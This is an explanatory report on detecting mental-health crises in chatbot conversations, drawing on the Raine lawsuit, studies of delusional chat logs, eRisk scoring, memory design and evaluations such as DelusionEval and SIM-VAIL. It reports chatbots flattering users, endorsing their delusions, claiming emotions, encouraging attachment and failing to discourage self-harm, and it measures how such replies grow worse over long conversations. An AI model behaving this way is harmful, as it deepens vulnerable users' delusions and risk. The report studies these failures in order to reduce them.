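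In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said, according to Claims Journal (2025), that Adam had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. He had told the chatbot that he repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and that they ignored him. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats and left out context. OpenAI gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and in December it said that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

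If Adam did ask people for help, his case is not clearly one that only the chatbot could see. The transcripts alone can show that he wrote about asking for help, but not whether he did, what he said, how clearly he said it or what people understood. A chatbot has the same difficulty whenever a user describes other people.

In February 2026, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that Judge Stephen Murphy had granted a petition to handle 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI together, and had paused them until a trial judge was assigned. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine suit among them. The cases are to proceed in San Francisco, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the Raines. On 1 December 2026, KQED reported that families there were still finding out whether the law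 could hold OpenAI responsible.

### What 19 users wrote as their beliefs took hold

The study by Moore and colleagues describes in the most detail what users write when a chatbot becomes part of a delusion. Its 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Some logs came from people who answered a survey between September 2025 and January 2026 and said that chatbot use had harmed them. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say AI has harmed them emotionally. The researchers left out logs in other languages, logs they could not process and logs that did not appear to show delusions.

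They built their list of signs by reading the logs and consulting clinical scales for psychosis, then cut it from 53 signs to 28, some about the user and others about the chatbot. A Gemini model read each message, along with the three before it, and scored from 0 to 10 how well the message matched each sign. A message counted as showing a sign if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for some signs. The table gives the results for the signs about the user.

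| Sign in the user's messages | Messages | Average share of a user's messages | Users with at least five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Implies the chatbot is sentient | 38,029 | 20.6% | 19 of 19 |
| Expresses friendship with the chatbot | 37,392 | 21.6% | 19 of 19 |
| Treats the chatbot as a person | 35,382 | 18.7% | 19 of 19 |
| Raises themes such as awakening or cosmic consciousness | 32,905 | 19.3% | 19 of 19 |
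| Endorses a delusion | 27,677 | 15.5% | 18 of 19 |
| Expresses romantic interest in the chatbot | 24,678 | 5.8% | 15 of 19 |
| Expresses isolation | 3,534 | 1.6% | 16 of 19 |
| Reports a mental health diagnosis | 2,477 | 1.4% | 15 of 19 |
| Expresses violent thoughts | 82 | 0.1% | 2 of 19 |
| Expresses suicidal thoughts | 69 | under 0.1% | 3 of 19 |

Nine users developed delusional pseudoscientific theories, four believed they had supernatural powers, and three felt that someone was watching them. One user, who believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI, died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Explicit suicidal statements made up about one in 5,700 of all messages from users and the chatbot, so a reader who sampled a few hundred would probably have found none, although unusual beliefs appeared on almost every page.

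Many of the larger counts are probably too high. The researchers checked the model's labels on 560 messages, and a majority of the human raters rejected 116 of the 299 labels it had applied. The majority rejected one of the ten labels for isolation and seven of the 12 for friendship. People checked every labelled message only for the suicidal and violent counts.

The more serious problem is that the study has no comparison group. All 19 users expressed friendship with the chatbot, so a detector based on that sign would flag all of them, along with an unknown share of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of other users. The study can show how common a sign is among people who came to harm, but not how likely someone who shows it is to come to harm. It also cannot show how often delusions leave traces in text, because the researchers excluded logs without such traces. Moore and colleagues say their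 list should not be used to classify conversations as delusional, and recommend the labels only for broad statistics or for choosing messages for people to read.

The sample is also likely to miss people who live alone and do not recognise that something is wrong. Logs reached the researchers only if the user or a relative believed the experience had harmed the user.

The early messages can look ordinary even in a conversation that ends in delusion. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character.

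### Two weeks in a shared flat

In a hypothetical case, Rosa shares a flat with Imran. She is applying for a grant to start a company, and over two weeks she becomes manic.

| Days | What Imran sees | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Rosa gets up an hour early, goes running and is unusually cheerful. | She asks for an outline of the application. |
| 4–6 | She talks through meals and can't stay seated. Her light is on at 3 a.m. | She sends 60 messages a day, some of them at night, and wants three versions of each section. |
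| 7–9 | She sleeps three hours and isn't tired. Parcels arrive every day. | She asks for a budget and a resignation letter, and says this is the best idea she has ever had. |
| 10–12 | She shouts at a neighbour and goes for fast drives at night. | She sends 150 short messages a day, switching between the budget, the pitch and the logo. She says she will sleep when it's finished. |
| 13–14 | She hasn't slept for two nights, has spent her savings and says strangers in the street know about the company. | She asks for a final proofread and a list of investors to email tonight. |

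Rosa has not hidden the parcels or the neighbour from the chatbot. She had no reason to mention them while working on a grant application, and she has little insight into what is happening to her. The transcript does show late hours, a rising number of messages, changes of subject and some grand claims. But Imran has much stronger evidence, and by the second week he hardly needs to know what she is typing to recognise that something is wrong.

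Suppose that Daniel, who is healthy, is applying for the same grant. The deadline is midnight on day 14. He works on the application at night because he has a full-time job, which he plans to leave if he wins. He sends the same messages as Rosa, including the resignation letter and the promise to sleep later. His flatmate sees him yawn at breakfast, complain about the form and fall asleep on the sofa. On day 15 he sleeps until noon.

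Daniel needs more sleep than he is getting, while Rosa feels no need for more. A chatbot could ask each of them how they feel after three hours in bed. Daniel would probably say he feels terrible. Rosa might say she has never felt better, and that answer would give the chatbot more information than two weeks of late-night messages had. But she might also say she is fine and ask again for the list of investors.

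## Signs that appear only across many messages or sessions

Rosa's request for a list of investors is worrying only because it follows the growing number of messages, the resignation letter and the promise to sleep later. A trajectory describes which signs a person shows over time, in what order, and whether they grow stronger or fade. A reader can spot a single sign, such as a statement of suicidal intent, in one message, but needs several messages, and sometimes weeks of them, to see a trajectory.

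In this invented example, a woman called Helen writes to a chatbot four times in ten days.

| Day | What Helen writes | Read alone | Read after her earlier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She has lost her job and can't see things improving. | Ordinary distress | No earlier messages |
| 4 | Her sister would have an easier life without her. | Guilt, or perhaps a suicidal thought | Hopelessness, and now a feeling of being a burden |
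| 9 | She asks how to add her sister to her savings account. | A banking question | Perhaps putting her affairs in order |
| 10 | She asks for help writing a page on how to feed and walk her dog. | Someone going on holiday | Perhaps arranging for the dog's care after her death |

Helen's request for a page about the dog does not prove that she is at risk. If she had written on day 9 that she had a job interview in another city, the same request would be reassuring. Earlier messages can make a request look either safer or more dangerous, and in both cases the chatbot can ask her where she is going.

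### How much the surrounding messages add

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much context helps language models judge suicide risk. They collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for words that might signal risk and extracted the conversation around each one, which gave 13,312 segments from 1,406 users. Psychology students and language models helped sort the segments into six categories, including no risk, suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and urging someone else towards suicide.

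In one segment, a user wrote about dying, but a friend's reply made clear that the user had just lost a game, and experts judged the risk low. In another, a user's slang looked harmless, but the messages around it described life as meaningless, and the experts judged the risk high. In 37.6% of the high-risk segments, the only warning words were indirect, such as metaphors and puns.

The table shows how well some of the models matched the labels. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, and a perfect score is 100. Every model received a few labelled examples. The researchers also trained the fine-tuned models further on their own data.

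| Model | Whole segment | Suspicious message only |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.4 | 73.4 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 77.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 84.2 | 74.9 |

Most of the stronger models scored a few points higher with context, but Qwen3-32B scored lower with it until the researchers fine-tuned it. All seven fine-tuned models scored 2.8 to 9.3 points higher with the whole segment. More messages seem to help most reliably once a model has learned to use them.

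Some of this benefit comes from the test's design. The people who labelled the data read whole segments, so a model given only one message had to reproduce their judgement without seeing the rest. The segments are also short, each covering at most 30 messages and an hour of conversation, apart from older messages that someone had replied to. Wang and colleagues note that they did not model users' long-term history, so their results apply to minutes rather than weeks.

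The researchers also showed eight models only the first 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each segment. The models recognised harmless conversations early, but they missed most suicide attempts until they had read most of the segment. The researchers had built each segment outwards in both directions from a suspicious message, so the opening often comes before that message, which may explain part of the delay. Even so, a monitor that checks only the start of a conversation would miss many of the most serious cases.

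### What a system needs to notice a change

To detect a change in Rosa, a system needs a baseline (a record of her usual state), memory that carries over between sessions, and a rule for when a difference is large or lasting enough to count as a change.

Suppose that Rosa usually sends about 12 messages a day and almost never more than 20, so 60 in a day is far outside her normal range. A nurse on night shifts who sends 60 messages every night is unusual compared with other users but not with her own past, so using her own baseline would prevent a false alarm. A baseline would not separate Rosa from Daniel, whose messages increase just as sharply because of his deadline, since it can show that someone's use has changed but not why.

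When someone first uses a chatbot during a crisis, the system has no earlier messages to compare with and may treat the crisis as their normal state. Tests on new accounts also cannot show how a system treats a user it has months of data on. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived. A system should not need any history to recognise such explicit statements.

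Shared accounts make it harder for a chatbot to learn what is normal for each user. If a father and daughter use the same login, the chatbot may miss her sleepless week because her messages are mixed with his. The chatbot's notes about her crisis could also affect its replies to him, hinting at something she hadn't told him.

A baseline that keeps updating can hide slow change. If a user writes 5% more each week, no week looks very different from the one before, yet the weekly amount doubles in about 14 weeks. Comparing each week with a fixed earlier period would reveal the increase, but it would also flag people who were writing more because they had changed jobs or had a baby.

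Memory doesn't help a chatbot connect messages that were deleted or sent to a different chatbot. Helen might delete the conversation about her sister, or discuss her despair with Claude and her dog with ChatGPT, and then neither company would have all four messages. The kind of notes a system keeps also matters. *MACBT* (2026) describes an experimental system that supports cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that works on patterns of thinking and behaviour. The system scored 2.29 out of 3 on measures of long-term support when it carried structured notes from session to session, and 1.72 when the notes lasted for only one session. A generic summary of past sessions worked much less well than structured notes because it left out details that the therapy needed.

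Stored notes can also be wrong. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which presents another memory system, warns that incorrect or outdated notes can affect later replies, and that notes about emotions are especially risky because feelings are often ambiguous. For example, a system that records a sarcastic remark as despair could mistake later jokes for warning signs.

The amount of evidence needed to act on a change in a user's messages can depend on the action. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would share information more cautiously when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Pausing an account takes more evidence, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that OpenAI may temporarily pause one after several chats in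 which the user appears to fixate on violence.

Counting repeated flags is reasonable, but it can exaggerate the evidence. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) used an automated detector to look for risky features in chatbots' replies. The paper treats a single flag as too little evidence of psychological harm and repeated flags as useful for monitoring over time. But after the detector had flagged one reply, it was more likely than usual to flag the next for the same reason, and different flags tended to appear together. Five flags in one conversation are therefore not five independent pieces of evidence. They could all come from one misreading, such as mistaking a novel about a cult for the user's own beliefs. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found, with simulated users, that a chatbot's behaviour can worsen as a conversation goes on, so a rule that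 counts flags on replies may also pick up changes in the chatbot.

### Scoring early detection

A detector that reads messages as they arrive must repeatedly either raise an alert or wait for more evidence. eRisk, a series of research competitions that began in 2017, tests programs on this. In its depression task, the organisers release Reddit users' writings in chronological order. After each release, every competing program either waits or raises an alert about a user, which it cannot withdraw.

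In *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, Losada and Crestani designed the competition's original scoring rule, the early risk detection error (ERDE), to penalise late alerts as well as wrong ones. A program's score is its average penalty per user, so lower is better.

| Program's decision | User at risk | User not at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after *k* writings | *c*(late) × *L*(*k*) | *c*(false alarm) |
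| No alert | *c*(miss) | 0 |

*L*(*k*) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*k* − *o*))

Here *k* is the number of posts and comments the program read before deciding, and *o* is a deadline that the organisers choose. *L*(*k*) is close to 0 well before the deadline, 0.5 at the deadline and close to 1 soon after it. Losada and Crestani suggest a penalty of 1 for a miss, and they also set *c*(late) to 1 where a late alert is as bad as none. The penalty for a false alarm can equal the proportion of users in the data who are at risk. In the first competition, this penalty was 0.129, according to *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019).

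Suppose one of ten users is at risk, the deadline is 50 writings, and each false alarm carries a penalty of 0.1. A program that flags only the person at risk, but does so after 55 writings, receives a penalty of 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + e^5), or 0.993, for the late alert. Its average penalty over the ten users is 0.0993, almost the same as the 0.1 for a program that never raises an alert. A program that flags all ten users after their first post receives almost no penalty for the person at risk and 0.1 for each of the nine false alarms, for an average of 0.09. Flagging everyone therefore scores better than flagging only the right person five writings late. If the accurate program had raised its alert after 45 writings, its average penalty would have been 0.0007.

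The results in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) show the same weakness. The test data contained 102 users with depression and 807 without. With a deadline of 50 writings, several programs that flagged almost everyone had an error of 0.10. Another program had the same error, but it found 65% of the users with depression and 29% of its alerts were correct. It needed a median of 69 writings to find those users.

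Parapar and colleagues acknowledge that ERDE is hard to interpret and that its penalty rises too abruptly. Since 2019, eRisk has also reported a score that multiplies F1 by a speed factor, which falls more gradually. An alert after 55 writings loses about 21% of its value under this score, compared with 99% under ERDE. The most accurate program in 2025 found 94% of the users with depression, after a median of eight writings, and 77% of its alerts were correct. Its F1 was 0.85, where 1 is perfect, or 0.82 after adjusting for speed.

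The scores measure how much text a program has read, not how long someone has been ill, so a detection after eight writings may come long after the illness began. In Losada and Crestani's original collection, researchers identified people with depression by searching for posts in which they mentioned a diagnosis. Some had been diagnosed years before, so most of their writing came after the diagnosis, and a program can flag them after one post without detecting any change.

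A chatbot may need to notice when someone who has been depressed for years gets worse. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) discusses this problem in a competition where every user was already at some risk. The paper argues that the task was to recognise when a user crossed a critical threshold, and that this may help explain why most teams scored poorly on early detection. To score systems properly on this task, researchers would need to know when each person's condition changed.

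### Whether risk builds gradually

In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) argues that danger in chatbot conversations often builds over a long exchange, and that most safety tests miss it because they assess single replies or the end of a short script. A user may sleep less, withdraw from other people and think about little except the chatbot without any message being obviously unsafe. Morrin proposes scoring every turn of a conversation and recording how many turns pass before the first high-risk sign.

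The argument is based largely on reported cases and on tests with simulated users, so it does not establish how often risk builds gradually. Several of the schizophrenia patients whom Emsley and colleagues followed instead relapsed within days, with no gradual worsening at their clinic visits. A person may also act on a suicidal impulse that was not there an hour earlier. A system that responds only to trends will miss these people, so chatbots also need to respond to single disclosures.

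Morrin argues that no one can reliably judge a person's mental state from a transcript alone. An agitated user and a calm one can write similar words, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least. Morrin proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, then checking how they slept. With users' consent, researchers could also link transcripts to health records to help identify which trajectories end in harm, which they cannot learn from conversations alone.

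### Remembering a crisis and responding to it

A chatbot can't tell what someone needs today just from remembering that they were suicidal last month. Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, using simulated users based on chat histories donated by 22 people. They varied the users' tone and health knowledge to create 1,584 versions, and ran 14,256 simulations of 60 sessions each. In two-thirds of these, the user had a crisis halfway through, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. The assistant, a version of Google's Gemma 4 model, had a memory system modelled on those of commercial chatbots.

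Advice was premature if it recommended longer-term steps before the user was ready, such as new routines for someone still in distress. It lagged if it offered only immediate calming to someone ready to plan ahead. After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. The rate was highest, at 18.4%, when users whose recovery had stalled returned to the subject of the crisis.

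The assistant rarely gave plainly bad advice, but it often left out support that clinicians expected, most commonly following up and helping to plan the next steps. When users did not mention the crisis again, it left out expected support in 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. When users brought the crisis up themselves, the rates were lower, at 31%, 38% and 67%.

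Some simulated users said they were fine while showing signs of lingering distress. The assistant timed its advice best with these users, and 89% of it was well timed. This doesn't show that the assistant recognised their distress, because one that gave only gentle, short-term advice would also score well. These users also began by mentioning the earlier crisis, so the test did not show whether the assistant would have connected their distress to it unprompted.

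The study measured one assistant's replies to scripted crises, not whether real people became safer, and language models did most of the scoring. Min and colleagues also caution that more intervention is not always better. A follow-up question might reveal a relapse, or it might be an unwelcome reminder for someone who had chosen not to talk about the crisis again.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

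OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes about earlier danger signs, meant to carry this evidence from one conversation to another. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to include and how long ChatGPT should consider it. In Helen's case, a note about her sister could lead ChatGPT to ask about her safety before helping with the page about the dog.

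OpenAI published these results in May 2026. They come from internal tests on conversations designed to be difficult, and they cover both the summaries and the related training that helps ChatGPT use earlier context.

| Improvement in safe responses | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---:|---:|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

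GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also found that the quality of replies in everyday chats stayed about the same, and that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

OpenAI did not publish the success rates behind these percentages. A 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, which would leave most test cases badly handled. In the post, OpenAI also does not say how long ChatGPT keeps the summaries.

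If evaluators gave whole marks from 1 to 5, an average accuracy score of 4.34 means that between about one in six and two in three summaries lost marks. The share is about one in six if every flawed summary got the lowest mark, and about two in three if each lost a single mark. Many of these errors may have been trivial, but a note that confused a friend's suicide attempt with the user's own could affect replies for as long as ChatGPT kept it.

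OpenAI has not published how often the system raises a false alarm, either by writing a summary about someone who is not at risk or by writing one that makes ChatGPT treat a harmless request as dangerous. The test on everyday chats does not show this, because the people most likely to be affected are those who once wrote something dark, such as novelists, nurses and people who have recovered. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*), and it could include these figures.

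### Memory and privacy

A company can tell that Rosa's 3 a.m. messages are new only if it has records from when she was well. It cannot know in advance who will become ill, so it would have to keep such records for everyone. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a company would keep records on about 1,400 people for each one who shows those signs in a given week.

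Safety summaries need much less data, because ChatGPT writes them only after a warning sign. Most users therefore have no summary, but a summary that begins with the warning sign contains no record of the person's normal state.

Users have limited control over these notes. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is turned off. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the same of chats that users keep out of their history, and adds that the company may keep copies of them for up to 30 days for safety purposes. This is reasonable, because someone hiding a plan could otherwise switch off the feature meant to detect it. But people who want to confide in a chatbot without leaving a record may say less, which would leave the system less to detect.

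Time limits reduce the harm that stored records can do. If the company deletes a note after a month, nobody can steal it later, and it can't affect how ChatGPT treats someone who has since recovered. The company can also store less detail. Rosa's baseline could be just her usual writing hours and daily message count, without the text. Those numbers would still reveal roughly when she sleeps, but not what she has confided.

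How long a chatbot should keep its notes depends on how quickly the danger develops. In most studies that measured them, the early signs of mania lasted between a week and a month on average. A 30-day record might therefore cover the whole change but contain little of the person's normal behaviour for comparison. Adam Raine's case developed over about seven months, from schoolwork in September to his death in April. If Helen had asked about her dog six weeks after writing about her sister, a system that deleted its notes after 30 days would have had no record of what she wrote about her sister, and she would have seemed to be going on holiday.

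## Why a chatbot in the conversation is not an outside observer

Imran recognises Rosa's mania partly because he sees things the chatbot can't, such as the parcels and the sleepless nights. He also isn't committed to her idea. When she tells him that strangers in the street know about the company, he can doubt it, however certain she is. A chatbot that has spent two weeks improving her application may be less likely to doubt her, even about things she types.

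The argument behind this worry has three steps:

1. An outside observer's judgement is useful partly because it is independent of the person's beliefs. When someone loses insight, another person can still notice that a belief makes no sense.
2. A replying model bases every answer on the conversation so far, which consists of the user's account and the model's own earlier replies. If it called Rosa's plan brilliant on day 7, that praise is part of the text it works from on day 12.
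3. The model's judgement, meaning the assessment that its replies express, can therefore drift along with the user's.

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose that 10 of every 100 business ideas like Rosa's are sound. A frank friend praises 8 of the 10 sound ideas and 18 of the 90 unsound ones, so 31% of the ideas the friend praises are sound. An agreeable chatbot praises 9 of the sound ideas and 72 of the unsound ones, so only 11% of the ideas it praises are sound. The friend's praise should roughly triple Rosa's confidence in her idea, while the chatbot's should barely change it. A second compliment in the same conversation adds even less, because the chatbot wrote it with the first one already in the conversation. Likewise, if a chatbot rarely expresses concern about anyone, its lack of concern is poor evidence that Rosa is well.

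In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain why a chatbot might agree too easily. Companies train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that support what they already believe. Models can therefore learn sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. When this agreement strengthens a user's belief, the user states it more firmly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply.

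Dohnány and colleagues tested this loop in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user worried about an event at work, and the other played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one increased paranoia in the other. But the researchers had told the chatbot copy which attitude to take, and some of those attitudes encouraged paranoia. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can happen, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would start it.

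### How replies change over ten turns

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how a chatbot's replies change during a conversation. In its method, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a vulnerable user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model scores the replies.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment. Each also had one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or glorifying an extreme mental state. The researchers ran all 30 combinations three times against each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns, each consisting of a message and its reply, but ended sooner if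 the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.

The main score ran from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful behaviour). On average it rose as conversations went on, and rose fastest with simulated users who had mania or psychosis, the conditions in which a real person is most likely to lose insight. Replies to healthy simulated users with the same six aims were much less concerning.

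Software sorted the conversations into four types by how the score changed.

| Type of trajectory | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| Low risk | It hardly rose. |
| Gradual escalation | It climbed over successive turns. |
| Early escalation | It rose after the first turn and stayed high. |
| Recovery | It rose and then fell. |

The recovery group shows that a chatbot can take a bad position and later move away from it, so agreement does not always lead to more agreement.

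The average rise is weaker evidence of drift than it appears. The model playing the user had instructions to plan messages likely to make the chatbot fail. Later messages may have been harder to answer well, in which case even a chatbot with no memory of the conversation would have scored worse on them.

Two further experiments come closer to testing the second step of the argument. The researchers found the first reply in a conversation to score 7 or more, then continued the conversation from that point twice, once with the original reply and once with a safer one. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning after the safer reply, and the gap did not clearly shrink over the next five turns. Some of this effect may have come through the simulated user, who was also responding to the safer reply.

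In the other experiment, the researchers wrote a calmer version of the user's message just before the concerning reply and had the chatbot answer again. This improved the reply much more consistently than replacing an earlier reply had. Both the user's account and the chatbot's own words influence the chatbot's next reply, but the user's latest message seems to matter more.

The scores are only moderately reliable. When 27 clinicians rated a sample of the exchanges, their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the scoring model's and at 0.41 with one another's. The model was therefore about as good a judge as one clinician, but clinicians often disagree about what is concerning. When announcing the study's publication in *Nature Medicine*, the University of Oxford warned that the results are not an estimate of how often concerning replies occur in ordinary use, because the tests deliberately put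 chatbots under pressure.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed real conversations instead of simulating users. It used 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each, from the logs of 18 users who had been psychologically harmed in the delusional spirals described earlier. The model being tested received the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked the reply for one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

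After each test, the researchers returned to the real log and continued to the user's next message, leaving the model's new reply out of the conversation. Each model therefore had to answer a user whom another chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had already been encouraging.

The table gives the share of replies that showed each of three groups of behaviours. The original replies are those users received at the time.

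| Replies | Delusion-related behaviour | Relationship-building | Helping with harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

The original figures are a poor baseline because the researchers chose stretches of conversation that contained the behaviours. Even GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. The original chatbots may also have had stored memories or hidden instructions that the test left out. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with GPT-4o under the same conditions, where GPT-5.4's rate of delusion-related behaviour was less than a third of GPT-4o's.

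Progress was uneven across companies and models. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusion-related behaviour in 64.1% of replies, more than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged in relationship-building about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear difference. Extra reasoning can fail when a model uses it to treat the conversation as fiction or role-play. Qwen3.5-397B often justified its replies this way, so it could continue a story that the user believed.

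A longer conversation history made several behaviours worse. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Even after they adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same kind of behaviour, each extra 100 messages raised relationship-building by about six percentage points and delusion-related behaviour by about four, and reduced discouragement of harm by about four. The extra messages had no measurable effect on sycophancy or on assistance with harm.

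This supports the third step of the argument but complicates the second. If models only copied their earlier agreement, controlling for that agreement should have removed the effect of conversation length, but it did not. Something else in a long conversation also matters, and the user's own messages are an obvious candidate.

The test may make a careful model look worse than it would be in use, because such a model might never have let a conversation reach such a point. It may also make models look better than they would be, because the main test used at most 20 messages and real delusional conversations can run to thousands. The automated checks matched the majority view of human raters only 77.9% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

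### Language that grows more delusional

If a chatbot's replies drift towards a user's beliefs, the user's language may change in response. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues simulated this in *AI Psychosis* (March 2026), using Reddit posts. They selected 1,166 people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal, and matched them with a comparison group who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. A small language model imitated each person's style from five of their posts, then exchanged messages with GPT-5 or one of two much smaller models for 34 turns.

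The researchers trained a program to score, from 0 to 1, how closely a text resembled the delusion-related posts. In conversations with GPT-5, the score rose by an average of 0.021 a turn for simulated users based on the first group, and fell by 0.013 a turn for the comparison group. The smaller models gave similar results.

These figures alone do not show that the chatbots caused the rise. The model playing the user had been given posts about paranoia and unreality to imitate, and it might have returned to those subjects whatever the chatbot wrote. The program may have measured the topic as well as the strength of a belief. One of the forums was about excessive daydreaming, which is not a delusion.

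A second part of the study gives better evidence. On each turn, the program scored the simulated user's latest message, and the researchers passed that score to the chatbot. The trend then reversed, and with GPT-5 the score fell by 0.019 a turn. The researchers had changed only what the chatbot received, so its replies must have affected the simulated user's language. The chatbot already had the evidence it needed in the user's message, but it usually responded more cautiously only when it also received the score.

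### Risky replies that come in runs

The automated detector in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* looks for eight behaviours in a chatbot's replies that could plausibly contribute to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot presents itself as human-like by claiming consciousness, emotions, a body or a life history. The others are encouraging attachment, offering itself as a replacement for people, promising unconditional agreement and helping to violate someone's privacy. A program that needs little computing power screens every reply, and a language model checks only those the program marks as suspicious. On test replies labelled by a person, 86% of the detector's flags were correct, and it found 76% of the risky behaviours, averaged across the eight.

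The researchers ran the detector on 6,237 replies from the DelusionEval conversations. It flagged 14.9% of them, compared with 1.5% in a sample of ordinary chatbot conversations. The flags also came in the runs mentioned earlier. A reply that came right after one encouraging attachment was about seven times as likely as an average reply to encourage it too. A reply that came right after a claim of emotion was nearly four times as likely as average to make another.

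Such runs are expected if the argument is right, but they could also arise without any drift. Suppose a chatbot claims to have emotions in half of its replies in one conversation out of ten, perhaps because those users ask for romance, and never in the other nine. The overall rate is then 5%. After one such claim, however, the chance of another in the next reply is 50%, ten times the overall rate, even if no reply influences the next. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to change a reply and see what follows, as Weilnhammer and colleagues did.

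The detector also reads only the chatbot's replies, so it measures the chatbot's behaviour rather than the user's mental state. Someone could become manic, as Rosa does, during a conversation in which the chatbot never claims to have feelings.

### What psychiatric records add

All of these studies concern text. To learn whether patients become more ill, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric records from the Central Denmark Region for their paper *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, published in *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica*. The records covered nearly 54,000 patients and more than ten million notes, written between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*).

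Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions had worsened in 11 cases, the largest group. In six cases, the chatbot seemed to have worsened suicidal thoughts or the patient had asked it about self-harm. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The records cannot show that chatbots caused the harm. Growing delusions may lead a patient to talk to a chatbot more, and the patient might have got worse anyway. The study had no comparable patients who did not use chatbots.

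The records also cannot show how often harm occurs. The 38 patients are about 0.07% of those whose records the researchers searched, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes probably don't mention most users' chatbot use. The 38 are also 30% of the patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot, but that figure could be far too high, since staff are more likely to write about a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble. Mentions of harm increased over time, which Aarhus University's *New research* attributes partly to greater awareness among staff. Østergaard believes the cases are the "tip of the iceberg", which is plausible, but the study cannot show how many more there are.

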